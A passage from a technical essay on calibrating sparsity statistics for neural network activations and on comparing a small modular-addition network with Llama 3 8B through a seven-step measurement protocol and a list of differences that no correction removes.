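They generated 256-dimensional vectors by adding up randomly chosen features from a set of 1,024. Each active feature had a random strength between 0 and 1, so they took half the number of active features as the correct answer. They then added noise, ran sparse coding and compared four measures with that answer:

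- The number of nonzero coefficients was too high.
- The final loss of the sparse coding procedure depends on the scale of the data, so it can't be read as a count.
- The sum of the coefficients divided by the largest one was close to the correct answer up to about 20, then levelled off.
- The loss divided by a similar scale factor behaved in much the same way.

Levelling off is a serious limitation because, although a reading of 8 is informative, a reading of 20 could come from data with many more active features. The limit also changed to about 16 with a larger dictionary and about 32 with twice as many features, so researchers using such a measure have to repeat the calibration with settings close to those of the real model.

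Deng and colleagues also tested data without sparse features, including normally distributed values and a heavy-tailed version of them. The two measures that had tracked the correct answer separated both kinds from the sparse data, but the number of nonzero coefficients did not reliably separate the heavy-tailed kind. Language model activations often have heavy tails, so the number of nonzero coefficients may not reliably show whether they contain sparse features.

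These results are about features, so they don't calibrate L0 or Hoyer sparsity for units. The same idea works for units, though. Suppose 50 units in a layer have random activations between 0 and 1, and every unit also gets normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. The table gives the expected readings at the two widths:

| Statistic | No noise, either width | Noise, 512 units | Noise, 14,336 units |
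|---|---|---|---|
| L0, zero threshold | 50 | 512 | 14,336 |
| L0, threshold of 0.1 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Effective number of units | 38 | 62 | about 2,900 |

The effective number, the squared ratio of the L1 norm to the L2 norm, starts at 38 instead of 50 because the activations are unequal. The noise raises it to 62 in the narrow layer and 2,900 in the wide one. Each inactive unit adds very little to the L1 norm, but the wide layer has over 14,000 of them. A researcher who saw only the noisy values might conclude that the layers work very differently, even though both have the same 50 active units.

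The threshold of 0.1 works well here because I chose it knowing what the noise looked like. In a real SwiGLU layer, there is no clear boundary between noise and small useful outputs, and Kong and colleagues found that many small negative values can matter together. Calibrating a statistic on simulated data shows how it responds to that kind of data, but not whether real activations are similar.

### A protocol for the comparison

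I would compare the two layers as follows.

1. **Match the recording site.** Record each unit's activation multiplied by the length of its output column, in both layers. Better still, train the addition network again with SwiGLU, which removes the difference in activation function instead of correcting for it.

2. **Fix the inputs.** Run the addition network on all 12,769 pairs. Run the language model on tokens from many documents, without padding and with first tokens reported separately. Running it on the addition prompts as well would show how much of the difference comes from the inputs.

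3. **Report several thresholds.** Give the share of units needed to hold 50, 80, 90 and 99 percent of the L1 norm. If the curves cross, neither layer is simply sparser. Add the change in loss when the remaining units are set to zero, since equal shares of the norm need not matter equally to the two networks.

4. **Measure baselines in the same way.** Compute every statistic on an untrained copy of each network, and on random values with the same distribution of pre-activations. Add a shuffled version of the activation table.

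5. **Give figures with and without dead units.** Use the exact count for the addition network. For the language model, state the sample size and the rule for counting a unit as silent.

6. **Compare equal numbers of units.** Draw many random subsets of the language layer, each with as many units as the addition layer has live ones, and report the average score and its spread. Report the full L0 too. This works for Hoyer sparsity and similar statistics but not for functional sparsity, because deleting the other 97 percent of the layer would change what the model does.

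7. **Repeat the training.** Train the addition network several times with different random seeds, and with at least two optimisers or settings of weight decay.

In step 4, the researcher has to shuffle each column of the table separately, which keeps every unit's own set of activations but breaks the link between units on the same input. Shuffling the values within a row would only change which unit has which value, so that row's L0, Hoyer sparsity and Gini index would stay the same.

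Even then, the average L0 can't change, because the table has the same number of active entries as before, but the variation in L0 between inputs can. In the illustrative addition layer, exactly 192 units are active on every input. After shuffling, the average is still 192, but the count for a single input typically differs from it by about 10. A change in variation after shuffling is evidence that the units are coordinated, which can't be inferred from the average active fraction.

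The repeated runs in step 7 should be compared at the same stage of learning, not after the same number of steps. Manir and Rupa did five runs that differed only in the seed. The delay before grokking ranged from 20,000 to 210,000 steps, and one run never generalised. Measuring every run at step 50,000 would mix networks that had learned to add with networks that had only memorised the training examples.

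Varying only the seed can also give false confidence. Sager and colleagues found that the effective number of units varied little between seeds but a lot between learning rules. A narrow range over ten seeds would suggest that the task determines the sparsity, even though the optimiser may be responsible.

### Differences that no correction removes

Dividing by the number of units assumes that a network twice as wide would use twice as many units. In the experiments by Sager and colleagues, the effective number under standard training was about 154 in a layer of 256 units and 332 in a layer of 2,048, so the share fell from 60 to 16 percent although the task was the same. Taking a random subset of a wide layer cannot correct for this, because a network trained at the smaller width would have learned to use its units differently.

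The two networks also differ in the range of inputs they handle. The addition network only adds, and most of its units contribute on every input. A language model has to handle arithmetic, recipes and computer code, so many of its units can be irrelevant to any particular token. A lower active fraction in the language model may simply reflect this wider range, so it is not evidence that the model handles each input more selectively.

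The layers also differ in their position in the network. The addition network's single feed-forward layer feeds directly into the answer, whereas most of the 32 layers in Llama 3 8B feed further layers. None of those 32 layers is the natural counterpart of the addition layer, and an average over all of them would not describe any one of them.

The two networks were also trained differently. Nanda and colleagues went through the same few thousand examples 40,000 times with strong weight decay, long enough for the decay to remove anything unnecessary from the network. A researcher can change these settings for the small network but can't retrain the large one to match.

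A researcher can train the addition network ten times from different seeds to measure how much its sparsity varies. For a model like Llama 3 8B, usually only one set of trained weights is available to download. Sampling more text makes the estimate for that model more precise, but it doesn't measure how much the figure would change if the same training started from another seed.
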